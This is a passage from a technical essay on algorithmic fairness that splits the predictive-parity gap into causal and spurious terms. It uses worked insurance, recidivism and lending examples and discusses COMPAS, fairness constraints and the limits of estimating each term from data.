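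As one remedy, Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that the bank predict default at a given interest rate. If Y means default at the standard rate, the effect returns to ten points whatever the bank does with the score. They consider it harder to deal with customers who change their payment habits to improve their scores. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) shows that a tool can satisfy a fairness criterion in its training data and violate it in use, because the decisions it informs change the outcomes. For the same reason, a causal term estimated from data from before a tool was used may be out of date.

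The designer usually chooses the outcome as well. If two groups offend equally often but police arrest members of x₁ more readily, group membership has no effect on offending and a positive effect on arrest. The world fixes both effects, but the choice to predict offences or arrests determines which one enters the causal term.

### Direct effects, mediated effects and responsibility

The causal term combines the direct effect of X with its effects through mediators. In the Berkeley model from the first section, gender affects admission only through the choice of department, and men are 14 points more likely to get in. Plečko and Bareinboim compare this with a second model, in which the department is irrelevant and being male adds 14 points directly. With a constant score, the causal term is 14 points in both models, even though the admissions officers discriminate by gender only in the second.

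The causal term can be positive even when men and women are treated equally at every score. In the first model, 70% of men and 50% of women apply to science departments. Science departments admit 80% of applicants of either gender, and arts departments admit 10%. A score that predicts admission from the department alone satisfies predictive parity. But if everyone who would apply to science as a woman would also apply to science as a man, two sevenths of the male science applicants would have applied to arts if they had been women. Their chance of admission would then have been 70 percentage points lower, so the causal term for science applicants is 2/7 × 70 = 20 points.

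The causal term also does not identify which decision produced a disparity. Suppose police arrest 40% of x₁ and 20% of x₀ for the same conduct, and a prosecutor then charges half of the people arrested in each group. The effect of group membership on being charged is ten percentage points, even though the prosecutor treats the two groups alike. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020) notes that a total effect accumulates over both decisions, and contrasts it with a measure of discrimination in the second decision alone, among people who were arrested. Economists similarly distinguish direct discrimination from "systemic" discrimination, which Bohren, Hull and Imas define as the difference between total and direct discrimination, as *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) explains. Systemic discrimination therefore includes the effects of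 unequal treatment at earlier stages.

Some effects involve no unequal treatment. Sex affects the risk of many diseases for biological reasons, so a medical risk score for those diseases will have a non-zero causal term. Whether an effect is objectionable depends on which pathways carry it and what justifies them. *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016) counts the direct path as discrimination, along with paths through "redlining" attributes, which stand in for the group, such as a postcode. It treats the rest of the total effect as explainable.

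A causal term of zero does not rule out discrimination either, since a direct penalty can cancel an advantage that comes through a mediator. Moreover, the term measures the effect of X on the outcome, not on the score. If group membership had no effect on reoffending, the causal term would remain zero at every score even if a designer added two points to the score of every member of x₁.

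## The spurious term: what a score reveals about people in each group

Adding two points to the score of every x₁ member would leave the causal term at zero. But the 7s in x₁ would then go to people whose records merit a 5, while the 7s in x₀ would still go to people whose records merit a 7. Members of x₁ would therefore reoffend less often than members of x₀ with the same score.

The spurious term measures this kind of difference by comparing the outcomes we would expect for the two sets of people under x₀. We call a person's expected outcome under x₀ their underlying risk.

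### Why a shared score makes group membership informative

The score depends on X and on the mediator W. W depends on X and on a background factor, U_W, which stands for everything about W that group membership does not determine. As with U₁ in the toy model, U_W has the same distribution in both groups overall, but not among people with the same score. If being in x₁ raises the score, part of an x₁ member's score of 7 comes from her group, so U_W must have contributed less to it than to an x₀ member's score of 7.

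A variable with several causes is called a collider because the arrows from those causes meet at it in the causal diagram. Holding a collider fixed creates an association between its causes, which statisticians call collider bias. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) gives the example of a university that admits people for their ability or their parents' wealth. Even if the two are unrelated among applicants, admitted students from poor families will tend to be more able than admitted students from rich ones, because they were admitted for something other than money.

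Pearl (2013), in *Linear Models*, complains that experienced reviewers for reputable journals reject papers because they doubt that such a bias can arise. Day, Loh and colleagues (2016), in *A Robust Example of Collider Bias in a Genetic Association Study*, produced it on purpose. They took 694 gene variants that affect height, which men and women should carry equally often because the variants lie outside the sex chromosomes. Among 142,630 participants in the UK Biobank, none of the variants was significantly associated with sex, but 222 were when the researchers held height fixed, and the height-raising versions were associated with being female. A woman who is 180 cm tall is unusually tall for a woman, so she probably carries more of these versions than a man of the same height. Height corresponds to the score here, sex to the group, and the variants to U_W.

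A dispute about pay discrimination involved the same effect. Some sociologists wanted to compare the qualifications of equally paid men and women, instead of the pay of equally qualified men and women. Pearl considers a linear model in which employers favour men in both training and pay, and pay also rises with qualifications. Men are then better qualified on average, yet men on a given salary can be less qualified than women who earn the same. He concludes that only the comparison of equally qualified people measures discrimination in pay.

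*Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* stresses that this pattern depends on the causes being able to substitute for each other, as they can in these examples. When group membership instead strengthens the link between risk and the score, the spurious term can be positive. Suppose half of each group drinks heavily, and 60% of heavy drinkers and 20% of other people reoffend, whatever their group or arrest record. A court flags everyone with a recent arrest. Police arrest 20% of people in x₀ whether or not they drink heavily, but in x₁ they arrest 90% of heavy drinkers and 30% of others.

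Of 100 members of x₁, the court flags 45 heavy drinkers and 15 others, and 30 of these 60 (50%) reoffend. Of 100 members of x₀, it flags 10 heavy drinkers and 10 others, and 8 of these 20 (40%) reoffend. Group membership has no effect on reoffending, so the causal term is zero and the spurious term is +10 points. Membership of x₁ makes everyone more likely to be flagged, yet flagged x₁ members have a higher underlying risk than flagged x₀ members, because an arrest is stronger evidence of heavy drinking in x₁ than in x₀.

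### A linear model with four scores

In a linear model we can calculate the spurious term for any choice of weights. Suppose a motor insurer predicts a customer's yearly claims, Y, from her weekly hours of driving, W. Measure Y in hundreds of dollars, and measure both variables relative to the average member of x₀. With X equal to 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₀, let

W = 2X + U_W

Y = X + 1.5W + U_Y,

where U_W and U_Y average zero and are independent of X and of each other. Members of x₁ drive two hours more on average, perhaps because they live further from work, and each hour adds $150 to claims. The indirect effect of membership is therefore 2 × 1.5 = 3. Adding the direct effect of 1 gives a causal term of 4, or $400, at every score.

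Suppose two customers, one from each group, have a score of 6 under the group-blind score 1.5W. Both drive four hours more than the average member of x₀. For the x₀ customer, all four hours come from U_W. For the x₁ customer, two come from group membership and two from U_W. If both belonged to x₀, we would expect claims of 6 from the x₀ customer and 3 from the x₁ customer, so the spurious term is 3 − 6 = −3. Given their actual groups, we expect claims of 1 + 6 = 7 from the x₁ customer and 6 from the x₀ customer. The gap is 1, which equals 4 − 3.

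Now let the insurer use any score of the form Ŷ = aX + bW, with b not zero. The people who would receive the score ŷ are those for whom

under x₁: a + b(2 + U_W) = ŷ, so U_W = (ŷ − a)/b − 2;

under x₀: bU_W = ŷ, so U_W = ŷ/b.

A person's underlying risk is 1.5U_W, so subtracting the second line from the first and multiplying by 1.5 gives

spurious term = −1.5(a/b + 2)

gap = 4 − 1.5(a/b + 2) = 1 − 1.5a/b.

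The insurer chooses a and b, while the 1.5 and the 2 are facts about claims and driving. Four choices show the range of results:

| Score | a | b | Causal term | Spurious term | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient predictor | 1 | 1.5 | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Group-blind score | 0 | 1.5 | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| Group weight doubled | 2 | 1.5 | 4 | −5 | −1 |
| All influence of X removed | −3 | 1.5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

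The group-blind score leaves a gap equal to the direct effect, and changing b does not remove it. If the insurer fits the best line through claims and hours without recording anyone's group, the weight on hours will exceed 1.5, because customers who drive longer hours are also more likely to be in x₁. But customers with equal scores still drive equal hours, so their expected claims differ between groups by the direct effect.

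Medical scores that omit race can have the same defect. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a race-blind model that estimates a 1.9% risk of diabetes for a hypothetical patient, when only 1.3% of similar patients have the disease. A clinic that screens everyone above 1.5% would screen this patient unnecessarily.

The effect of leaving out the group attribute depends on how much predictive information it adds to the other features. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) reports a logistic regression that was only slightly less calibrated without the group attribute than with it. The two groups' confidence intervals overlapped in every score decile, although this does not rule out a small gap.

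Doubling the weight on group membership makes it too large. Customers from x₁ then claim $100 less than customers from x₀ with the same score, so an insurer that set premiums by the score would overcharge customers from x₁ relative to those from x₀.

The indirect effect of 3 does not affect the gap in any of the first three rows because it raises the causal term and lowers the spurious term by the same amount. If members of x₁ drove ten hours more than members of x₀ instead of two, the causal term would be 16, but the spurious term for the group-blind score would be −15, so the gap would still be 1. A small gap is therefore no evidence that group membership has a small effect on the outcome.

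Because ŷ dropped out of the calculation, each row of the table applies at every score. In other models the spurious term varies with the score. In the toy model of reoffending, for example, it was −16 points for flagged defendants and zero for the rest. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) summarises such varying gaps with a weighted sum that gives more weight to scores that are common in both groups. Positive and negative gaps offset each other, so the sum can be close to zero even when predictive parity fails at most scores.

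### Corollary 1 and the name "reverse-causal"

The first row of the table is an instance of Corollary 1 in Plečko and Bareinboim's paper. It states that in a linear model with a continuous outcome, an efficient predictor has a spurious term equal to minus the causal term. To derive it, let membership of x₁ raise W by p, let each unit of W raise Y by q, and let the direct effect be d. The causal term is d + pq. The efficient predictor gives X the weight d and W the weight q, so the people who would receive the score ŷ are those for whom

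under x₁: d + q(p + U_W) = ŷ, so qU_W = ŷ − d − pq;

under x₀: qU_W = ŷ.

Underlying risk is qU_W, and the difference between the two lines is −(d + pq).

The proof in the paper's appendix has a plus sign before pq in the x₁ line. That sign would make the spurious term for the insurer's efficient predictor +2 instead of −4, but the appendix ends with the correct result. The same proof treats qU_W as each person's actual outcome under x₀. This is true only on average, since U_Y also affects the outcome, but the corollary needs only the average.

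Plečko and Bareinboim label the second term "reverse-causal spurious". They do not define "reverse-causal", but they explain that predictive parity requires the term to be "exactly the reverse of the causal effect", as it is in the corollary. The name also suits the inference behind the term, which goes from the score back to its causes.

The label describes what predictive parity requires, and many scores do not meet the requirement. If the insurer subtracted 4.5 points from the group-blind score of every x₁ customer, the spurious term would be +1.5, with the same sign as the causal term, and the gap would be 5.5.

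### When group membership changes nobody's score

In the last row of the table, the insurer subtracts three points from the group-blind score of every x₁ customer, which cancels the three points added by their two extra hours of driving. The score becomes −3X + 1.5(2X + U_W) = 1.5U_W, so a customer would receive the same score in either group. The people who would score 6 as members of x₁ are therefore the same people who would score 6 as members of x₀, with the same underlying risk. This makes the spurious term zero, so the gap equals the causal term of 4.

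In any model to which the two-term formula applies, linear or not, if X changes nobody's score, the gap at each score equals the causal term at that score. A designer who removes every influence of group membership from the score achieves statistical parity, but leaves nothing to offset the effect of membership on the outcome.

A constant score has the same property. In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) analyse the same linear model with letters in place of the numbers, and require the direct and indirect effects of X on the score each to be zero. Their solution gives both X and W a weight of zero, so everyone receives the same score. The score in the last row would fail their test because its direct effect is −3 and its indirect effect is 3, even though the two cancel. Both scores leave a gap of 4, but the constant score uses none of the insurer's information about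 how much individual customers drive.

Statistical parity alone does not make the spurious term zero. In the earlier population, half of each group drinks heavily. A court that has data on drinking only for x₁ might flag the heavy drinkers in x₁ and a random half of x₀. This satisfies statistical parity because the court flags half of each group, but 60% of the people flagged in x₁ reoffend, compared with 40% in x₀. Group membership still has no effect on reoffending, so the 20-point gap is entirely spurious. It arises because everyone flagged in x₁ drinks heavily, while those flagged in x₀ include people who do not.

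### The designer's levers

A designer can change the spurious term through the choice of features, through their weights, and by adjusting the finished score.

An accurate score relies more on group membership when the insurer has fewer features or less accurate ones. Suppose the insurer has only customers' own reports of their driving hours, and random error accounts for half of the variation in reported hours within each group. If hours and errors are both normally distributed, a customer who reports two hours more than her group's average drives only one hour more on average. An x₁ customer and an x₀ customer who report the same hours then differ by one hour in U_W instead of two. The spurious term of the group-blind score shrinks from −3 to −1.5, and the gap grows from 1 to 2.5. An efficient predictor based on these reports would add 2.5 points for membership of x₁, compared with 1 for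 a predictor based on true hours.

If the insurer may not use group membership, it could narrow the gap by adding a proxy for it, such as a postcode. This would make the score more accurate because postcode is correlated with group membership, which is also why using it might count as redlining.

The weights affect the gap only through their ratio, a/b. Halving the weight on hours in the efficient predictor therefore produces the same gap, −1, as doubling the weight on group membership. A designer could create such a gap by accident. Many machine-learning methods shrink weights towards zero to avoid fitting noise, and a gap opens if they shrink the weight on hours more than the weight on group membership.

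Adjusting a finished score can reduce the gap only if it changes which people share a score. Multiplying every score by ten has no effect on the gap. Adding c points to the group-blind score of every x₁ customer changes the gap from 1 to 1 − c, so adding one point closes it and reproduces the efficient predictor.

When the final product is a yes-or-no decision, the designer can instead adjust the rule that turns scores into decisions. Benger and Ligett's method for doing this assumes that the scores are calibrated within each group, but real scores are only approximately calibrated. They prove that the resulting gap is at most twice the largest calibration error, both among the people selected and among those rejected. For example, if no score is more than three percentage points from the true outcome rate in its group, the gap cannot exceed six points. The gaps in their experiments were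 considerably smaller than this limit.

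## When the two terms cancel

A designer who wants predictive parity has to use these levers to make the spurious term equal minus the causal term at every score that members of both groups receive. Nobody can observe the causal term directly, but she can make the terms cancel without estimating either of them, by predicting outcomes accurately.

Suppose defendants have zero, one or two prior convictions, with a third of each group in each class. Group membership doesn't affect convictions, but it doubles the risk of reoffending at every level. An efficient predictor gives all defendants their true risk:

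| Prior convictions | Score in x₀ | Score in x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Both groups receive the scores 0.2 and 0.4. The x₁ members who score 0.2 have no convictions and would have a risk of 10% as members of x₀, so the causal term is 20 − 10 = 10 points. The people who would score 0.2 as members of x₀ have one conviction and a risk of 20% under x₀, so the spurious term is 10 − 20 = −10 points. At 0.4 the causal term is 20 points and the spurious term is −20 points, so the terms cancel at both scores.

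In the toy model of reoffending with a direct effect, an efficient predictor gives the two groups no score in common. Only x₀ members score 0.1 and only x₁ members score 0.8, so there is no gap between the groups at either score, and predictive parity holds trivially.

### Why an accurate score has no gap

Proposition 1 in Plečko and Bareinboim's paper states that an efficient predictor satisfies predictive parity. To prove it, take the members of group x who have the score ŷ. They may have many different combinations of confounders z and mediators w, and their outcome rate is an average over those combinations:

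P(y | x, ŷ) = Σ P(y | x, z, w) P(z, w | x, ŷ), where the sum is over all z and w that give the score ŷ.

The first factor does not condition on ŷ because x, z and w already determine the score. Since the predictor is efficient, every P(y | x, z, w) in the sum equals ŷ, and so does their average. The outcome rate at the score ŷ is therefore ŷ in both groups.

Plečko and Bareinboim state the proposition for the standard fairness model, but the proof uses no causal assumption. The proposition therefore holds even if an unrecorded drug addiction affects both earlier convictions and later offences. The confounding term may then differ from zero, and if it does, the spurious term offsets the causal and confounding terms together.

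The same proof works for a score that uses only some of the recorded features. In *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt show that E[Y | X, S], the expected outcome given group membership X and any set of features S, always satisfies predictive parity. S could be just a postcode, or it could be empty, in which case everyone receives their group's average outcome rate. In Broward County, that would be 0.51 for every Black defendant and 0.39 for every white one. Liu and colleagues call such a score "pathological" because it meets the criterion but does not distinguish between members of the same group.

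Predictive parity requires group membership as an input, unless membership adds nothing to what S already reveals about the outcome, but it requires little else. As Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, a score equal to one minus the true risk also satisfies it, because people with equal scores still have equal risks. A court that used this score to detain the highest scorers would detain the defendants with the lowest risk.

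### How accuracy limits the gap

Real scores only approximate the expected outcome. Liu and colleagues prove that a score close to the efficient predictor in accuracy must also be close to calibrated in each group. They define the calibration gap as

E | Ŷ − E[Y | Ŷ, X] |,

the average distance between a person's score and the outcome rate among members of the same group with that score. They define the excess risk as the score's average loss minus the average loss of the efficient predictor, where the loss is a penalty for inaccuracy such as the squared error. Their bound is

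calibration gap ≤ 4 √(excess risk / κ),

where κ depends on the loss and equals 1 for squared error. The same bound applies to the average difference between the outcome rate at a score in a person's own group and the rate at that score overall.

The theorem assumes a yes-or-no outcome and scores between 0 and 1. The loss must be a Bregman divergence, a type of function for which the best prediction is the true expected outcome, and it must grow at least as fast as κ times the squared error. Squared error and logistic loss, which many classifiers minimise, both qualify. The theorem makes no causal assumptions and does not require the score to use group membership.

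For squared error, a short proof gives a better constant. The excess risk is then the average squared distance between the score and the efficient predictor. Among members of one group with the same score, the outcome rate is the average of the efficient predictor's values, so it differs from the score by at most the average distance between the score and those values. An average distance is never more than the square root of the average squared distance, so the calibration gap is at most √(excess risk). If the excess risk is 0.0001, the calibration gap is at most one percentage point, compared with four under the general theorem.

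Some scores reach this limit. Suppose the two groups are equally common among people with any given record, and being in x₁ directly raises the outcome rate by ten percentage points. The best group-blind score lies halfway between the two groups' rates, so it is five points too low for x₁ and five too high for x₀. The excess risk is 0.05² = 0.0025, and its square root is 0.05.

The bound does not work in reverse, since predicting the group average for every member leaves no calibration gap but may be very inaccurate. An auditor usually can't calculate the bound either, because they don't know the efficient predictor's loss. Liu and colleagues therefore tested it indirectly, using logistic regression to predict which of 48,842 adults in a census data set earned more than $50,000. As they added training examples, the loss and the predictive-parity gap fell together, and the gap by race approached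 zero. The loss and the gap both rose when they removed features or restricted the weights more tightly. Differences in error rates between the groups did not shrink with more data.

Under squared-error loss, the excess risk is the sum of three parts. The first comes from limited training data, and the second from a model too simple to fit the true pattern. The third is the variation between groups among people with the same recorded features, which a group-blind score cannot capture.

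### Scores that leave out sex or race

COMPAS does not adjust for sex. In the Broward County data, Corbett-Davies and Goel found that fewer than 50% of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5, and this two-point difference held across the scale. A judge who detained everyone with a 7 would therefore detain women who were less likely to reoffend than some of the men she released.

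Corbett-Davies and Goel attribute the gap to women reoffending less often than men with similar criminal histories. If they are right, this is the same failure as in the insurer's group-blind score, where nothing cancelled the direct effect of group membership. But they measured only outcome rates, not the causal and spurious terms. An unrecorded difference between men and women that sex does not cause would produce the same graph.

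Some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, use separate tools for men and women. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this practice because it promotes accuracy. The defendant had objected on due process grounds, so the court did not decide whether the practice violates equal protection.

COMPAS does not take race as an input either, yet its scores come close to predictive parity by race, as Chouldechova also found. This may be because race has little direct effect on reoffending in these data, which Plečko and Bareinboim estimate to be close to zero.

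Race-blind medical scores can err in opposite directions for different groups. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* describes scores that can lead clinics to screen too many White patients and too few Asian patients, with worse results for both. Adding race as a risk factor typically corrects such errors, though the paper warns that this may be politically unacceptable even where legal. This evidence also consists of outcome rates at given scores, which do not separate the two terms.

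### Too few people from one group

Including group membership is not enough if the designer has too little data to estimate its effect. Suppose she has data on 100 members of x₁ with a certain record, and their true outcome rate is near 50%. Her estimate of that rate will typically be off by about five percentage points. If she has data on 10,000 members of x₀ with the same record, her estimate for them will typically be off by about half a point. She may then give members of the two groups the same score even though their true risks differ.

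The guarantee from Liu and colleagues is weaker for small groups. The calibration gap within a group is at most 2 √(excess risk / (κ × the group's share of the population)). With squared error and an excess risk of 0.0001, this limit is 2.8 points for a group that makes up half the population and ten points for one that makes up 4%. Liu and colleagues also show that, for some populations, the gap shrinks no faster than 1/√(pn) whatever the learning method, where n is the sample size and p is the group's share of the sample. Halving the gap in those populations takes at least four times as much data.

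Scarce data matters most when the relationship between record and outcome differs between groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel observe that if group membership added no predictive information, a designer could train a score on data from enough white men and apply it to everyone. When membership does add information, she needs data from enough people in each group to learn how the relationship differs.

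Plečko and Bareinboim trained a predictor on simulated samples of six sizes, from 1,000 to 10,000 people, 20 times at each size. As the samples grew, the predictive-parity gap, averaged over the 20 score bins, approached zero. The average causal and spurious terms did not approach zero but cancelled each other. This is direct evidence of cancellation, because the researchers estimated both terms and checked the causal one against the true potential outcomes. However, the groups in the simulated population were equal in size, so the simulation illustrates a general shortage of data rather than the problem of a small group.

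### Fairness constraints

A designer may also deliberately prevent cancellation by limiting how much X can influence the score. Plečko and Bareinboim used data from the 2018 American Community Survey to train two predictors of whether government employees earned more than the median of $42,000. The unconstrained predictor came close to predictive parity but was far from statistical parity. The second, with the direct and indirect effects of sex removed, came closer to statistical parity but had a larger predictive-parity gap. The same trade-off appeared in their reoffending data. They reported only the total gap in both cases, but the pattern is consistent with the formula when a designer weakens the offset.

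Constraints on decisions have a similar result. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) consider a court that weighs the crimes it prevents against the cost of detention. They prove that if the court must detain an equal share of each group, its best rule is to apply a different risk cut-off to each.

Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated these cut-offs for violent reoffending in Broward County, where police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. If the court would otherwise detain everyone with a risk of at least 25%, equal detention rates require cut-offs of about 16% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. (The paper prints these two cut-offs the other way round, but its discussion makes sense only in this order, since the group with higher risks needs the higher cut-off.)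 With these cut-offs, the court detains additional, lower-risk white defendants and releases the least risky of the Black defendants it would have detained. The reoffending rate therefore falls among detained white defendants and rises among detained Black defendants. At a common cut-off this rate already tends to be higher in the group with the higher overall risk, so requiring equal detention rates would usually widen the gap.

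### Cut-offs on a score that satisfies parity

A flag can have a gap even when the underlying score has none. In the example with prior convictions, suppose the court flags everyone who scores 0.4 or more. In x₁ it flags people with one or two convictions, 60% of whom reoffend. In x₀ it flags only people with two convictions, 40% of whom reoffend, so the gap is 20 points.

The flagged members of x₁ would have had an average risk of 30% had they been in x₀, so the causal term is 60 − 30 = 30 points and the spurious term is 30 − 40 = −10 points. The flag combines people who score 0.4, where the terms cancel, with people who score 0.8. Group membership greatly affects the risk of people who score 0.8, and no one in x₀ has that score to offset the effect.

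Sometimes no decision rule can repair this. Benger and Ligett begin with a simple constraint. If a share μ of a group receives a flag, and outcome rates are p among those flagged and q among the rest, then the group's overall rate is

π = μp + (1 − μ)q.

If flagged people are riskier than the others, p must therefore exceed π. If the scores are calibrated, p also cannot exceed the highest score in the group. In the example, p would have to be above 46.7%, the overall rate in x₁, but no higher than 40%, the top score in x₀, so no rule can satisfy predictive parity unless it treats everyone in at least one group alike.

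If the groups' risks overlap more, parity becomes possible. For a given share of people flagged, a cut-off best separates high risks from low ones within a group, with a lottery among people exactly at the cut-off if necessary. Replacing some of these decisions with a lottery that doesn't depend on the score moves both p and q towards the group's overall rate. A designer can use this to match one group's rates to the other's. Benger and Ligett's algorithm searches the pairs of rates that both groups can reach and selects the pair with the smallest loss. The solution is typically a cut-off in one group and a partly random rule in the other.

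The method was applied to FICO credit scores. Under the most accurate rule without a parity constraint, 91% of the white people and 79% of the Black people predicted to repay did so. Among those predicted to default, 20% of white people and 13% of Black people repaid. The algorithm found a rule under which these repayment rates were 91% and 23% in both groups, and overall accuracy fell from 88.2% to 86.8%.

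Benger and Ligett assigned each COMPAS score from 1 to 10 the reoffending rate among Black and white defendants combined, and treated the result as calibrated. The most accurate rule with parity flags Black defendants who score 5 or more. No cut-off for white defendants gives the same rates (6 comes closest), so the rule for white defendants has to involve chance. It may flag one white defendant but not another with a higher score.

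In a third test, the scores were only approximately calibrated. Benger and Ligett predicted income in California and compared men with women over 100 random splits of the data. On average, men's and women's outcome rates differed by 0.5 percentage points among people predicted to have a high income and by 0.4 points among the rest. Accuracy was 81.7%, compared with 81.9% without the constraint. All three applications concern outcome rates after a cut-off, and none estimates the causal or spurious term.

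A cut-off can also magnify the effect of group membership on decisions. *Mind the Gap* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) describes a company that has previously hired 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants, and has no other information about them. An efficient predictor scores women 0.49 and men 0.51. If the company hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, it hires all the men and none of the women, so a difference of two percentage points becomes one of 100. Predictive parity does not detect this change because it compares men and women who receive the same decision, and here no man and woman do.

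### When nobody's score depends on their group

A score is counterfactually fair if no one would receive a different score as a member of the other group. Without confounders, the spurious term of such a score is zero, so its gap equals the causal term. This seems to conflict with a result in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023). The paper identifies causal graphs in which counterfactual fairness is equivalent to predictive parity, which it calls "calibration".

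The two results are consistent because Anthis and Veitch assume that group membership does not affect the outcome, so the causal term is also zero. In their example, a bank has data only on its own customers, and people choose the bank partly because of their group and their finances. This selection makes group and finances associated among the customers. A customer's finances affect whether they repay a loan, but their group membership does not.

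With the causal and spurious terms both zero, only the confounding term could produce a gap. That term is also zero if the score captures all the information about repayment in customers' finances, because people with the same score then have the same chance of repaying.

This last condition is stricter than counterfactual fairness. The earlier tool, which gave every defendant the same score, was counterfactually fair but had a gap of 12 points. The gap would be the same if the age difference had arisen from selection into the data. The equivalence therefore fails for some coarse scores, and it can fail for a yes-or-no prediction in the same way as in the earlier cut-off examples.

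Anthis and Veitch tested their result by adding a simulated group attribute to census data on income and then biasing the data in three ways. Their counterfactually fair predictor had a calibration difference of 0.4 percentage points when selection depended on the predictors, 22 points when selection depended on the outcome, and 82 points when group membership distorted the recorded outcome. The decomposition would lead us to expect a large difference in the last case, because group membership changes the recorded outcome, which makes the causal term large, and a counterfactually fair score provides nothing to offset it. Anthis and Veitch did not estimate the two terms.

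They also assume "faithfulness", which means that variables are independent only where the causal graph implies it, never because separate effects offset each other exactly. But an efficient predictor creates such an offset whenever group membership affects the outcome, as a result of fitting the data and not by coincidence. Their theorem therefore covers cases with nothing to cancel, while Proposition 1 also covers cases where large effects cancel.

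### Coarse features that harm a group

Because E[Y | X, S] satisfies predictive parity for any features S, a designer can disadvantage a group by choosing S badly. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to people in minority neighbourhoods. They imagine a bank that wants to refuse Black applicants, so it predicts default from postcodes alone, ignoring income and credit history.

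Suppose 80% of x₁ and 20% of x₀ live in the south of a city, where 20% of borrowers in either group default. Everyone else lives in the north, where 10% default. The bank predicts risk from location alone and refuses anyone above 15%, so it refuses 80% of x₁ and 20% of x₀. But half the southern applicants in each group have a risk of 5% and the other half a risk of 35%, and their credit histories would show which is which. If the bank also used credit histories, it would refuse only 40% of x₁ and 10% of x₀. The score based on location alone and the score that adds credit histories both satisfy predictive parity.

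A designer can also blur only one group's scores. Corbett-Davies and Goel did this with the Broward County data by repeatedly pooling low-risk and high-risk Black defendants and giving everyone in each pool its average risk, which leaves the scores calibrated. They measured accuracy as the probability that a random reoffender scores higher than a random non-reoffender, which is 0.5 for a worthless score. With a cut-off of 25%, Black and white defendants had equal false positive rates only once this probability had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57 for Black defendants. The court would then detain Black defendants who are, in Corbett-Davies and Goel's words, "simply unlucky" rather than the most dangerous.

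A defender of predictive parity can reply that the criterion concerns what a score means in each group, and that accuracy needs a separate test. The bank's postcode score would fail that test, because using it leads the bank to turn away profitable customers. An auditor with the applicants' incomes and credit histories could build a better score and count how many people in each group it would move across the cut-off.

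This reply is sound, but anyone who gives it accepts that predictive parity alone is not enough to show that a score is fair. The accuracy test also depends on data that the bank may never have collected. An auditor who sees only scores, groups and outcomes cannot distinguish a bank that discarded credit histories from one that had none. Decomposing the gap would not help her, because the two terms cancel under either score if there is no confounding. The average causal term over all members of x₁ is also the same whichever features the bank uses.

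## Estimating the two terms from data

An auditor who has everyone's group, score and outcome can calculate the predictive-parity gap directly. To split it, she needs one more number at each score. Let m stand for P(yₓ₀ | x₁, ŷ), the outcome rate that members of x₁ with the score ŷ would have had as members of x₀. Without confounders, the two terms are

causal term = P(y | x₁, ŷ) − m

spurious term = m − P(y | x₀, ŷ).

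Nobody observes m, because we only see how these people fared as members of x₁. If the auditor's estimate of m is wrong, she can't detect the error from the sum of the two terms, because it cancels when she adds them.

A randomised drug trial faces a similar problem, since no patient both takes the drug and goes without it. The trial can still measure the average effect, because the untreated patients show how the treated ones would have fared on average. Members of x₀ with a score of 7 cannot serve as the comparison group for members of x₁ with a score of 7. The right comparison group is the members of x₀ who would have scored 7 had they been members of x₁, and their records do not show who they are.

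### Two models with identical data

Plečko and Bareinboim do not discuss this problem for their two terms, but a small example of our own shows that the standard fairness model does not settle the split. Let X and U be independent tosses of a fair coin, and let the outcome and the score both equal the mediator, so that Y = Ŷ = W. Two models differ only in how W arises:

Model A: W = U in both groups.

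Model B: W = U in x₀, and W = 1 − U in x₁.

Changing someone's group has no effect on W in Model A but flips it in Model B. In both models, half of each group has W = 1, so the data are identical. Randomly assigning people to groups would not distinguish the models, because half of each group would still have W = 1.

At a score of 1, everyone has the outcome, so the gap is zero. In Model A, group membership affects nobody, so both terms are zero. In Model B, the members of x₁ who score 1 have U = 0. If they had been in x₀, they would have had W = 0 and no outcome, so the causal term is 1 − 0 = +1 and the spurious term is 0 − 1 = −1. At a score of 0, the signs reverse.

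The score is an efficient predictor in both models. Predictive parity can therefore hold either because there are no effects to cancel or because the largest possible effects cancel each other, and even unlimited data may not be enough to tell which case holds.

The example has precedents, including one that *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) takes from Pearl, about a bet on a fair coin. In one version, a player wins by guessing the toss correctly. In the other, the player wins whenever the coin lands heads, regardless of the guess. Guessing heads has an average effect of zero in both versions, but a different guess would have changed every result in the first and none in the second.

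*Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* (Gilligan-Lee, Yīng and colleagues, 2025) explains such cases by counting unknowns. A person may have W = 1 in both groups, in neither, only in x₁ or only in x₀. The shares of these four types add up to one, so three are unknown, but the data supply only two numbers, the share of each group with W = 1.

In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim prove that if X influences the outcome through mediators, data cannot determine the effects of X among people selected by their mediators or outcomes, even when the whole causal diagram is known. Calculating these effects requires matching each person's record under x₀ with the same person's record under x₁, and nobody observes both. Selecting people by a score computed from the mediators usually raises the same difficulty, except when the score is constant, because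 then the selection excludes no one.

They consider this result a point against counterfactual fairness and doubt that anyone could use that criterion to detect bias in practice. The same objection applies to the causal term in their later theorem, which averages these effects over all records that receive a given score.

### What the data do determine

The average of the causal term over all members of x₁ does not have this problem. Without confounders, it is simply the difference between the two groups' outcome rates. With confounders, it is

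Σ [P(y | x₁, z) − P(y | x₀, z)] P(z | x₁), summing over all values z,

which compares the groups among people of the same age and sex and then weights the differences by how common each combination is in x₁. In the two-coin example the average is zero in both models, because the +1 and −1 in Model B offset each other.

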